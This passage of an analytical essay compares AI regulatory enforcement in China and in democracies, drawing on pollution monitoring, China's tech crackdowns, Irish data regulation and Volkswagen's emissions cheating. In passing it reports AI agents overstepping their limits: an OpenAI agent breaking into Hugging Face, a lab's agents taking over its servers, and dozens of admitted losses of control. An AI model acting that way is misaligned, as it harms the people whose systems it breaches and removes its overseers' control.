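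California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed the break-in, and Beijing took 119 days to prohibit Meta's purchase of Manus after Meta announced it. But Beijing's decision was final, and Meta obeyed. California has only asked a judge for an order, and OpenAI can contest the facts and the law, then appeal. The Chinese state is therefore much faster at enforcing a decision, though these two cases don't show that it reaches one sooner.

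Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to users. Florida filed the first suit by a state on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of putting speed and profit ahead of safety. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more attorneys general sued in October. Such cases can multiply because nearly every state has a consumer protection law that its lawyers can adapt to chatbots without waiting for an AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

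The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC can compel documents and testimony. But under its general power against deceptive practices, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It has to obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it, a process that may take years.

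Companies can use the courts too. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 to block a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that it would destroy trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A Chinese developer that objected to a question from the CAC would be very unlikely to sue.

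American enforcement is slow and untidy, but it does not depend on one government's willingness to act. If the White House wanted to protect a favoured AI company, it would find it hard to call off all the state attorneys general, who include Republicans in Iowa, Alabama and Florida and a Democrat in California. Provincial officials in China can also act against a company, but they all answer to the same Party leadership. If that leadership wants the company left alone, nobody else has the standing to prosecute it.

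### The same detectors in China

If a Chinese AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company would be just as alert and could publish what it found, but much of what followed in the American case would not happen. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how the Chinese government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced activists since 2012. People in China can complain online about fraud or a bad product, but they have no network of investigative journalists, campaign groups and public-interest lawyers to turn a complaint into pressure on a state-supported company.

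Wang gives several examples of censorship. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. After the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised surveillance and a planned national internet identity system, the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. None of these cases involved a company hiding a dangerous model, so they are indirect evidence of what would happen to someone who exposed one. But a journalist or engineer who knew of these cases would have good reason not to expose a dangerous model, especially if it was a source of national pride.

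The censorship is partial. Wang notes that Chinese media can discuss job losses and scams, and that a court ruling against a company that fired a worker because of AI received wide attention. The state also collects complaints for its own use, as Jiangsu's officials did during the 2026 campaign. It may learn of some incidents sooner than a Western government would, because CAC rules in force since November 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents on their networks within hours. If a Chinese lab's agents took over the lab's servers, as OpenAI's did, Beijing might know the same day, if the lab noticed and reported it.

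The missing detectors matter most when officials overlook a breach or choose to ignore it. In the earlier example, officials noticed one breach in five and punished one in ten of those, so a company expected cheating to cost it 40 million yuan. Suppose that journalists, employees and outside researchers each also had a one-in-five chance of noticing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the four groups, including officials, would notice a breach is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Even if officials still punished only one in ten of the breaches noticed, the expected cost would rise to about 118 million yuan, and a company with 50 million to gain would comply. In reality, all four groups would often notice the obvious breaches and miss the hidden ones, so the improvement would be smaller. The example also assumes a penalty as heavy as closure, which American fines seldom approach.

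### The incidents nobody has reported

Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that most of this openness was voluntary. OpenAI chose to publish its report, invited the outside researchers and set their questions, and Anthropic decided what to disclose about Claude. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The 27 cases public by November were at most about a third of the losses of control it admitted to California. A company that faced worse publicity, or expected no victim to come forward, might have disclosed none.

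The objection is right about the reports but less right about how the story became public. Hugging Face announced the break-in and insiders talked to journalists without needing OpenAI's permission. The figure of more than 80 came from a state investigation and reached the public in a court filing. If Bonta's case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over records it has so far withheld, and can punish it for refusing. Chinese officials could probably get the same records faster, but nobody could make them tell the public what they had learned.

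Even a complete list of known incidents is still little guide to the unknown ones. A method biologists use to count fish in a lake could help. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and then count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's search of its logs found 80 incidents, while a separate outside search found 40, of which 20 were already on the company's list. The company would have found half of the outsiders' incidents, so a reasonable estimate is that its 80 are also half of the total, which would be 160. The two searches together would have found 100, leaving about 60 undiscovered.

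The true number would probably be higher, because both searches would tend to find the most conspicuous incidents. Even a rough estimate would need an outside team that could search the same logs as the company and decide for itself what to look for. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a large part of the logs for one week, but did not let them decide for themselves what to look for.

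## When enforcement is left to local authorities

Provincial officials enforce many of China's national AI rules, and their provinces gain jobs, tax revenue and prestige from the companies they police. Some democratic regulators are in the same position. Under EU data law, for example, Ireland takes the lead in supervising American technology companies whose taxes help fund its government.

Beijing steers local officials by setting targets and promoting those who meet them, and economic growth has long been among the most important targets. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, point out that such strong incentives can get results but also tempt officials to cheat, especially when they supply the figures themselves. Beijing wants both growth and obedience to its rules, but local officials can easily show growth, while a breach they overlook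 may never be discovered.

Even an honest official may have reason to go easy on a local company. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company's breach exposes the whole country to an expected loss of 1 billion yuan, and that closing the company would cost its home city 100 million yuan in wages and tax. A city with 1% of China's population would bear about 10 million yuan of the expected loss. The national government would want to close the company, but the city would be 90 million yuan better off leaving it open.

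In the earlier example, a company stood to gain 50 million yuan from a breach and to lose 2 billion if officials closed it. If officials have a 10% chance of detecting the breach and always close a company they catch, the expected cost of cheating is 200 million yuan, so the company complies. If reluctant local officials search less carefully and the chance drops to 1%, the expected cost falls to 20 million, less than the gain, and the penalty no longer deters the company. Beijing could restore deterrence by raising the penalty above 5 billion yuan, but the city would have more to lose from enforcing it.

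### What cities offer AI companies

Chinese localities often compete for AI companies by offering subsidies, according to the introduction to *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone*, a translation of one Shenzhen district's rules by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In February 2025 Shenzhen announced a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics and offered to cover up to 60% of a company's computing costs, capped at 10 million yuan, according to a report on the website of China's State Council. That July, Shanghai offered vouchers for up to 30% of the cost of renting computing power, with a total budget of 600 million yuan (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more*, 2025). Guizhou promised awards of up to 5 million yuan for applications of large models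 (China Daily, 2025).

Some of this money depends on filing or registration. Pi and colleagues note that Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. According to its Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, the city also subsidises companies that buy access to models filed with the CAC, normally by up to 1 million yuan a year each. Zhuhai's draft plan of March 2025 would refund up to half of a company's spending on computing power, or up to 60% if the company had filed its algorithm or AI service. A company that spent 10 million yuan on computing power could therefore gain another 1 million by filing.

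These payments partly align local interests with national rules. Installing filters cost a factory money and brought its city little. An AI company that files can collect a subsidy, and its city can count another approved product. The money may also lead small companies to file when they would otherwise have ignored the procedure.

But the subsidies reward a company for getting a filing number, no matter how careful its safety assessment was. City officials who want more filings have a reason to help companies pass. In February 2026 Shenzhen promised companies professional help with large-model filing and security evaluation, according to EyeShenzhen (2026), a local English-language news site. That help could make the products safer, or it could just teach companies how to pass. Companies file with Guangdong's provincial CAC office, so Shenzhen's own officials do not decide who passes. But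 that office belongs to the provincial Party committee, whose leaders also want Shenzhen's companies to do well.

There is very little direct evidence that local officials shield AI companies from national rules. The lawyers who described the filing procedure in 2024 disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests, which suggests that practice varied. But that variation may reflect differences in staff and experience as much as in loyalty to local companies. Successful shielding would also leave little evidence, because a company that officials never inspect does not appear in any list of violations. Researchers have much better evidence on pollution, where they can compare what officials reported with what instruments recorded.

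### False readings and selective enforcement

China's central government once relied on local environmental bureaus to collect air pollution readings, and it did not validate them. An official could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. The public grew suspicious after 2008, when the American embassy in Beijing began to publish its own hourly readings, which were usually higher than the official figures. Around 2013 the central government automated the system, and monitoring stations began to send it their readings in real time.

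Greenstone and colleagues used this change to measure how much officials had been hiding. They identified when each of 123 cities switched over and compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after that date. They focused on PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, because the stations kept the same instruments for measuring it.

Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre after the switch and stayed higher. Satellite measurements did not jump on the same dates, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The average after the switch was about 100 micrograms, so the old figures had left out roughly a third of the pollution.

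Separate estimates for 74 cities showed a statistically significant increase in 33 of them. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that the estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities. The problem therefore went beyond a few bad officials. Underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

Officials can limit their cleanup to the places that Beijing measures, even when the readings are accurate. China has several hundred national monitoring stations on its rivers, and from 2003 the central government linked their readings to officials' promotion. A station detects only pollution from upstream, so a dirty factory just upstream of it could harm an official's career, but an equally dirty one just downstream could not.

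*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared polluting factories just upstream and just downstream of water-monitoring stations. The upstream factories discharged at least 57% less organic pollution, measured by the oxygen needed to break it down, but they also produced about 24% less from the same inputs.

The evidence points to enforcement as the cause of the productivity gap between upstream and downstream factories, rather than to officials placing the stations in areas that were already cleaner. The government chose the sites in the 1990s, mainly for hydrological reasons, before the readings affected anyone's career. Guojun He and colleagues found that the gap appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries. It came mostly from cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion. Upstream factories also paid higher pollution fees than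 downstream ones, although they polluted less.

These officials knew how to enforce the rules and had the power to do it. The targets helped somewhat, since average water quality at the stations improved a good deal between 2002 and 2007, but officials focused on the readings and neglected much of the river.

The filing procedure also assesses models at only one point, just before a public launch. If Beijing promoted provincial officials based on how many chatbots companies filed and how well those chatbots refused forbidden questions, the officials would have good reason to press companies on both, but little reason to ask about a model that a laboratory kept for its own use.

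### Inspectors from Beijing

At the end of 2015 the central government began sending inspection teams into the provinces. Most of the inspectors came from the environment ministry and the Party's central offices. Each team stayed for about a month, made unannounced visits to factories, took complaints from the public and examined how local officials had done their jobs. By the end of 2017 the teams had visited all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China.

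*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) reports that the authorities punished more than 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. The fines came to 1.4 billion yuan, an average of about 48,000 yuan for each punished company. A fine of that size would matter little to a power station, so the danger to officials' careers probably did more to change behaviour than the fines.

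Karplus and Wu examined sulphur dioxide readings from coal power plants. Pollution fell by 25 to 27% while inspectors were in a city, then returned to its previous level within about two months. In later estimates, the initial fall was larger, at 25 to 52%, and a little over half of the improvement disappeared. In both cases, the plants had the equipment and knowledge to cut pollution quickly, but not enough reason to keep doing so after the inspectors left.

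Studies of city air, where pollution comes from many sources besides power plants, are less consistent. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, which covers 285 cities, reports a lasting fall in sulphur dioxide and PM10 but not in the overall air quality index. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports no significant effect on sulphur dioxide. There is good evidence that central inspectors can change how local officials and companies behave for a month, but much weaker evidence that the change lasts.

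Plants that answered to the central government went back to polluting fastest. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which Beijing wants clean air and self-interested local officials get in its way. Karplus and Wu suggest that the central authorities may have been unable or unwilling to keep up the pressure. City regulators also struggle to discipline a state-owned company that answers to officials above them.

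### When the public can see the data

By 2020 the Chinese government had much better information about individual polluters. Sensors at 24,620 large plants, which produced more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions, sent hourly readings to regulators and to public websites. Yet many plants kept breaking emissions limits even though regulators could see the breaches, and about a third had done so in 2019.

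In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2022), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether complaints would make a difference. They randomly divided the plants into a control group and several groups that would face complaints if they broke the limits. Over eight months, volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations. Some complained privately to the regulator or the company, while others complained publicly on the social network Weibo.

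Public complaints cut violations by more than 60% compared with the control group. Private complaints had much less effect, even though their wording was almost the same. The researchers also arranged for some of the Weibo posts to receive ten extra likes and shares, when a typical post would have had fewer than one. Officials were 40% more likely to reply to these posts and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant.

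The researchers tested whether officials had only moved their attention from one set of plants to another by targeting 95% of plants in some cities and 70% in others. If inspectors' time was limited, the remaining plants should have behaved worse in cities where volunteers targeted more plants, but they did not. *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, attributes lax enforcement largely to a lack of public pressure rather than a shortage of inspectors. In the published version of their paper, Buntaine and colleagues suggest that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding trouble with the public.

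The effects of complaints to the central inspection teams did not last as long. Karplus and Wu found that plants that drew complaints cleaned up more than others during an inspection but also resumed their earlier practices sooner. People were not especially likely to complain about the dirtiest plants, perhaps because they could not tell which those were. The volunteers in the experiment, by contrast, had the official readings, and their complaints were not limited to the period of an inspection.

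The Chinese public can make enforcement stricter, even without independent courts or a free press, if the state publishes evidence and tolerates complaints. For AI, it publishes very little. A volunteer could check whether a video had a label or a chatbot displayed its filing number, but the public register contains nothing about a model's dangerous capabilities. The state also encouraged complaints about factories during its own "war on pollution", and it might be less welcoming to volunteers who embarrassed a leading AI company.

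### Local interests in democracies

American counties have also manipulated air monitoring, though in a milder way. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency allows many stations to measure particles only once every six days, and it publishes the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

The air around these stations contained 1.6% less particulate pollution on days when they took measurements than on other days. In counties whose recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, the difference was more than 7%. The difference did not appear around stations that took measurements every day, and it disappeared when a station shut down.

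Local governments probably contributed to this. A county that breaks the pollution limit faces tougher rules for its factories, and the area can lose federal road money if it keeps failing. Zou found that officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue an air-quality warning, which asks people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. Monitoring infrequently saved only about $12 million a year nationwide.

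The 35% in China is an estimate of false reporting, whereas the 1.6% in the United States is a real but temporary improvement in air quality, so the figures don't show that Chinese officials cheated twenty times as much as American ones. Zou's comparison of days would not reveal whether anyone had falsified the readings, but it does show that local officials in a democracy also respond to how they are monitored.

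Ireland is a closer parallel to AI, because its regulator supervises a few very large technology companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, the country where a company has its main European base usually leads cross-border investigations. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. In recent years ten corporate groups have paid about half of the country's corporation tax. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, the Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money, and lost in 2024.

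Other European regulators have long complained that the Irish Data Protection Commission is too slow and too lenient. If they object to one of its draft decisions and cannot reach agreement, a board of European data regulators settles the dispute, and the Irish regulator has to follow its ruling. The Irish regulator first proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to explain how it used people's data. After the board intervened, the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. The Irish regulator had also planned not to fine Meta for transferring European data to the United States, but the board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion in 2023.

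The Irish regulator may have been cautious because it expected the companies to appeal, and it has not been especially timid about AI. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the regulator complained that it had received too little information. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data.

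Under both the Irish arrangement and China's filing procedure, a company deals first with the authorities of the place that hosts it, and a higher body can step in. The European board must follow a legal procedure and give its reasons, which is slow, but any of Ireland's fellow regulators can start the process. Beijing can send inspectors or take over a case much faster, but only if somebody at the centre knows about the problem and wants to deal with it.

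Enforcement by American states depends less on a company's home government. California sued OpenAI even though it has more to lose than any other state from damage to the company, and Iowa and Alabama, which have no leading AI developer to protect, could investigate too. For general-purpose AI models, the EU has avoided the problem it had with Ireland by giving enforcement to the European Commission.

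### Factories and frontier models

The evidence from pollution applies best to the AI industry's thousands of small companies. In China's algorithm register, 76% of organisations had registered only one algorithm by November 2025, according to Pi and colleagues, and the five with the most entries, led by Tencent and ByteDance, accounted for less than 2% of all entries. National officials cannot follow so many companies closely, so they need local officials and platforms to find missing labels and unfiled apps. But city officials may well be lenient with a promising start-up.

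China has perhaps a dozen frontier developers, mostly in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and they are large and well known to the national government. If the CAC assigned ten full-time inspectors to each, it would need about 120 people, which is a small number for a national regulator, though it might struggle to find that many with the right skills. A mayor could hardly conceal a company as famous as DeepSeek, and national agencies dealt with Manus themselves rather than leaving it to a city. Local protectionism is therefore probably less of an obstacle to China's control of frontier models than to its control of factories.

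But city officials could still help a company hide part of its work. They provide land, electricity and subsidised computing power, so they may know about a new data centre or a large training run before Beijing does. A company might show national inspectors its public models while training another elsewhere, and city officials would have little reason to mention the hidden model if they hoped to share in the company's success.

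National inspectors would also find a model's capabilities much harder to measure than a chimney's emissions. A sensor can record sulphur dioxide every hour, and satellites provide a rough check for falsified local figures. Scientists used air samples from outside China to trace emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 to eastern China. No comparable instrument records what an unreleased model can do. Automation solved much of the problem of false air readings by removing local officials from the reporting, but automatically sending a company's own safety scores to Beijing would still leave the company in charge of the measurement.

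A close relationship with Beijing does not ensure that a company will obey, either. The power plants that answered to the central government were the quickest to resume polluting, and local regulators could do little about them. A provincial CAC official who found a serious fault at one of the country's leading AI developers might face the same difficulty. The official's safest course would be to wait for instructions, and the leadership might have its own reasons not to send any.

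## When the state depends on the firms it regulates

A national government that polices its leading companies has a conflict of interest. It wants them to obey its rules, but it also wants them to beat foreign rivals, pay taxes and supply its army and police. Beijing can overrule city officials who shield a company, but nobody has the same authority over a national government that does so.

A government can be lenient by writing rules so loosely that the conduct it wants to tolerate never breaches them. It can also give inspectors too little money or access to find much, or do nothing about what they find. To outsiders, any of these can look like inability. A regulator without a laboratory cannot test AI models, but a government that has left it without one for years may prefer it that way. If the same officials, with much the same laws, act within days of the leadership changing its mind,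 they could probably have acted before.

### Why regulators do too little and then too much

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang built a model of Chinese regulation around such reversals, described in Zhang's 2024 book *High Wire* and in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*. The model is a pyramid, with the top leaders above the regulators and the regulators above the companies and the public. The model's three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

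In a hierarchy, regulators answer to the leaders above them. While those leaders support an industry, or their wishes are unclear, regulators are safest doing little. Once the leaders demand strictness, doing a lot becomes safer, and agencies compete to show their loyalty. Regulation is therefore volatile, swinging between laxity and crackdown. Bad news also reaches leaders slowly, so they often learn late about the harm an industry is doing, and later still about the harm their crackdown has done. The results are fragile because even a well-meant intervention can cause so much damage that the leaders abandon it. Zhang sees the same pattern in China's Covid policy.

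The lax phase can last a long time. For two decades, almost all Chinese technology companies raised money abroad through holding companies that controlled the Chinese business by contract instead of owning it. This arguably evaded a ban on foreign investment in the internet sector. Companies described these structures in their share prospectuses, so officials almost certainly knew about them. Zhang explains in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the government neither approved nor prohibited the practice. A 2015 draft law proposed stricter controls, but the final law of 2019 left them out.

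### Ant, Alibaba and DiDi

Ant Group had presented itself as a technology company, which helped it avoid the licences and capital requirements of a financial one. In late 2020 it was about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $320 billion, more than JPMorgan's. On 2 November four regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they issued jointly with banks. The next day the authorities suspended the share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. Zhang thinks officials were genuinely worried about financial risk, although Jack Ma's criticism of them helped bring the matter to the top leadership.

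On Christmas Eve the competition regulator announced, in one sentence, that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its platform and its competitors'. The announcement sent Alibaba's shares down by more than 13%, which cost shareholders over $100 billion, about 35 times the eventual fine. The regulator fined the company $2.8 billion four months later, a record for a Chinese competition case, and the shares rose.

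The CAC used similar methods against DiDi. It announced an investigation two days after the company listed its shares in New York in mid-2021, and soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. It fined DiDi $1.2 billion a year later, and the company could not register new users again until January 2023.

These cases leave little doubt that the Chinese state can compel its largest private companies. They also suggest that its earlier leniency was largely a choice. Some of the law was weak; until 2022, for example, the maximum fine for failing to report a merger was only 500,000 yuan. But once the leadership wanted stricter rules, regulators drafted them within weeks.

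The crackdown is much weaker evidence that companies will obey a particular rule. A penalty deters a breach only if committing the breach makes punishment more likely. The earlier condition for compliance, *p* × *F* ≥ *G*, left out the chance that the state punishes a company that has obeyed. If that chance is *q*, the company complies when

(*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *G*

Suppose that during a crackdown a company has a 10% chance of being closed if it breaks a rule and an 8% chance if it obeys. If it would lose 2 billion yuan by closing, breaking the rule adds only 40 million to its expected loss. If it can gain 50 million by breaking the rule, it will do so, even though it fears the government.

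Something like this happened when the campaign spread from finance to e-commerce, ride-hailing and tutoring. Tutoring companies could not save themselves by following the old rules, because in 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Fear may still have made other companies more cautious and more likely to consult officials before trying anything new, but it led them to watch the leadership's mood at least as closely as the rules.

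The crackdown also contributed, along with a slowing economy, to large Chinese technology companies losing more than $1 trillion in market value. Zhang thinks it widened the gap between them and their American competitors just as the AI boom began. By early 2022 the government was already signalling that it would ease the crackdown.

### Are China's AI rules lenient on purpose?

Zhang argues that this relaxation shaped China's AI rules. The state makes policy for the AI industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products, so it has little commitment to restraining the industry. American limits on chip exports gave the state another reason to help its companies. Zhang argues that it uses the rules partly to signal to investors and officials that the leadership wants AI to grow. Only the rules on control of information stay strict. Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once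 a danger is obvious, but warns that by then it may be too late.

One way to test this is to look at what officials changed between draft and final rules. The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version in July. Sun and Zeng compare the two in detail in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The CAC also published draft rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describe the changes.

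| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative AI, 2023** | | |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is accurate and objective | Companies must take effective measures to improve it |
| Banned output | Companies must retrain the model within three months | Companies must stop and remove the output, with no deadline for retraining |
| Fines under the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
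| **AI companions, 2025–26** | | |
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Only services offering continuous emotional interaction |
| Training on users' conversations | Requires each user's separate consent | Requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Users who mention suicide | A human must take over the conversation | The company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
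| Children | Need a guardian's permission for emotional companions | May not have virtual partners or relatives; under-14s need consent for other companions |

Companies helped bring about the 2023 changes. Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among those whose comments appear to have influenced the final text. Six other agencies, including the economic planning agency, joined the CAC in issuing it and added articles on promoting innovation.

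The evidence broadly fits Zhang's account, but the table makes the 2023 rules look more lenient than they were. No company could have guaranteed the accuracy of all its training data, so the draft would have put every developer in breach and left officials to choose whom to punish. Officials can enforce the milder duty more consistently. Dropping a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) hardly reduced deterrence for a large company. Officials also later tested chatbots before launch, which the published measures had not explicitly required.

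Another change to the 2023 rules supports Zhang better. Only the final text explicitly exempts models never offered to the Chinese public. This was a good way to give Chinese laboratories room to catch up, if the government wanted to do that.

The rules on AI companions suggest which requirements the Chinese government will negotiate. Almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations, and Singer and Sheehan (2026) correctly predicted in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that officials would soften the consent clause. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding expected officials to weaken the requirement that training data reflect "core socialist values" as well, but they kept it. Officials reduced the commercial burdens, kept the ideological requirements and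 made the rules on children stricter.

Ding argues that outsiders underestimate how often Chinese companies resist the state. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, reportedly refused to give their customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. The state could surely have forced them, but it needed their cooperation and success.

Yet even the softened companion rules led ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to remove the companions that users had created. They did so on 15 July 2026, the day the rules took effect, after only ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reported that the companies cited uncertainty about the rules and that many users were angry. Tencent's Yuanbao made similar changes, according to Quartz (2026).

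The largest fine under the companion rules is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and applies only when a breach harms someone's life or health. ByteDance would not have upset so many customers to avoid that. It may have feared an order to stop the service, or trouble with the CAC over its other products. Or the companions may have earned too little to justify the work of making them safe. Whatever the reason, mildly worded rules and small fines don't reliably predict how a Chinese company will behave. But a company will drop a minor feature much more readily than it will stop training its next frontier model.

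### Does Beijing tighten control when it feels strong?

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue instead that Beijing tightens control over technology companies when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. From 2017 to early 2020, China was trying to catch up with the United States and regulated AI lightly. During the crackdown, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so leaders thought China could withstand the damage. Then ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, growth dropped to 3.1% in 2022, and officials softened the generative AI measures.

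DeepSeek's success in early 2025 helps test Zhang's argument against Singer and Sheehan's, because Chinese AI looked strong again while the economy was still weak. If Zhang is right, Beijing has little reason to become stricter unless AI threatens social or political stability. Singer and Sheehan would expect some tightening, limited by the weak economy. Since then, officials have introduced labelling rules, run a larger campaign against AI products and restricted researchers' travel. Zhejiang provincial officials reportedly began to screen investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders.

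This record fits Singer and Sheehan's theory somewhat better, but not decisively. Officials also softened the companion rules, and in February 2026 Singer and Sheehan described a three-year trend towards simpler compliance, although Chinese companies still faced perhaps the heaviest burden in the world. The theory also rests on only four periods. Anyone looking back can easily assume that leaders felt confident whenever they were strict. And because technology and the economy rose and fell together until 2025, we can't tell from the earlier periods which mattered more.

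Tighter control does not necessarily make AI safer either. Officials can keep DeepSeek's knowledge in China by screening its investors and limiting its employees' travel, but they can't learn from these measures whether its models are dangerous. Heads of Chinese laboratories said in July 2026 that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing model weights, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai. At the same time, the government was reportedly considering limiting exports of China's most advanced models. Such limits could keep dangerous weights off the internet, but the laboratories could still train dangerous models.

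Singer and Sheehan's theory implies that China would be least willing to enforce an internationally agreed limit on its laboratories when it had fallen behind, which is also when the laboratories would have the most to gain from breaking the limit.

### The state as a customer

Governments may also depend on AI companies to stay in power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared records of unrest across China since the early 2010s with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. They found that local unrest led to more purchases, which reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more, for the government and for commercial customers. The purchases gave the state control over its population and gave the companies money and experience, so each had a reason to keep the other strong.

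The study does not measure whether officials overlooked these companies' breaches, and facial-recognition companies are not frontier laboratories. A large customer can also make demands by threatening to take its business elsewhere, but that threat weakens as the customer comes to rely on the product. If the police used one company's model to monitor unrest across the country, the government would struggle to close that company over a failed safety test.

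Democratic governments have similar ties. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An official who wanted to withdraw one of their models might have to persuade the department first.

### Volkswagen

Germany's treatment of Volkswagen shows how badly a democracy can police a company it depends on. Volkswagen is one of the country's largest employers, and the state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes at its shareholders' meetings and two seats on its supervisory board. From about 2008, the company sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The cars released far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the tests. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

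German officials had reasons to look for such software. European law had banned it since 2007, and the European Commission's own scientists reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory. But Germany's vehicle authority relied on laboratory tests, usually by contractors that the manufacturers paid, so it had no good way to catch Volkswagen. The government could have required road tests, since the equipment for them existed. Instead, it often defended German carmakers in Brussels. In 2013, for example, it held up an agreement on carbon dioxide limits for new cars.

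American researchers and regulators uncovered Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University about $70,000 to test three diesel cars on the road. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated, and Volkswagen confessed in September 2015 after the EPA threatened not to approve its new models.

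The scandal cost Volkswagen more than $20 billion in the United States. In 2018 German prosecutors fined it €1 billion, of which only €5 million was a penalty and the rest was confiscated profit. American officials had little to lose by exposing a German company. They were not unusually vigilant, having missed a deadly fault in General Motors' ignition switches for about a decade.

### The race with China

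Politicians in Washington often defend leniency towards AI companies as a way to stay ahead of China. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China and that companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two days earlier he had urged Congress to resist an "emergency moratorium", Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*.

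Johnson's two claims need different support. If America stopped training frontier models and China did not, America could lose its lead while the danger remained. This is a serious argument against a one-sided halt but a much weaker one against an agreement that both countries could check. It also gives no reason to trust companies to regulate themselves, because a law requiring them to report break-ins and admit inspectors would slow them down very little.

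Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race back to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article argues that the idea of a race has since crowded out useful policy in both countries and undermined cooperation. Companies that would benefit from light regulation have an obvious interest in promoting this idea, though the competition may still be real.

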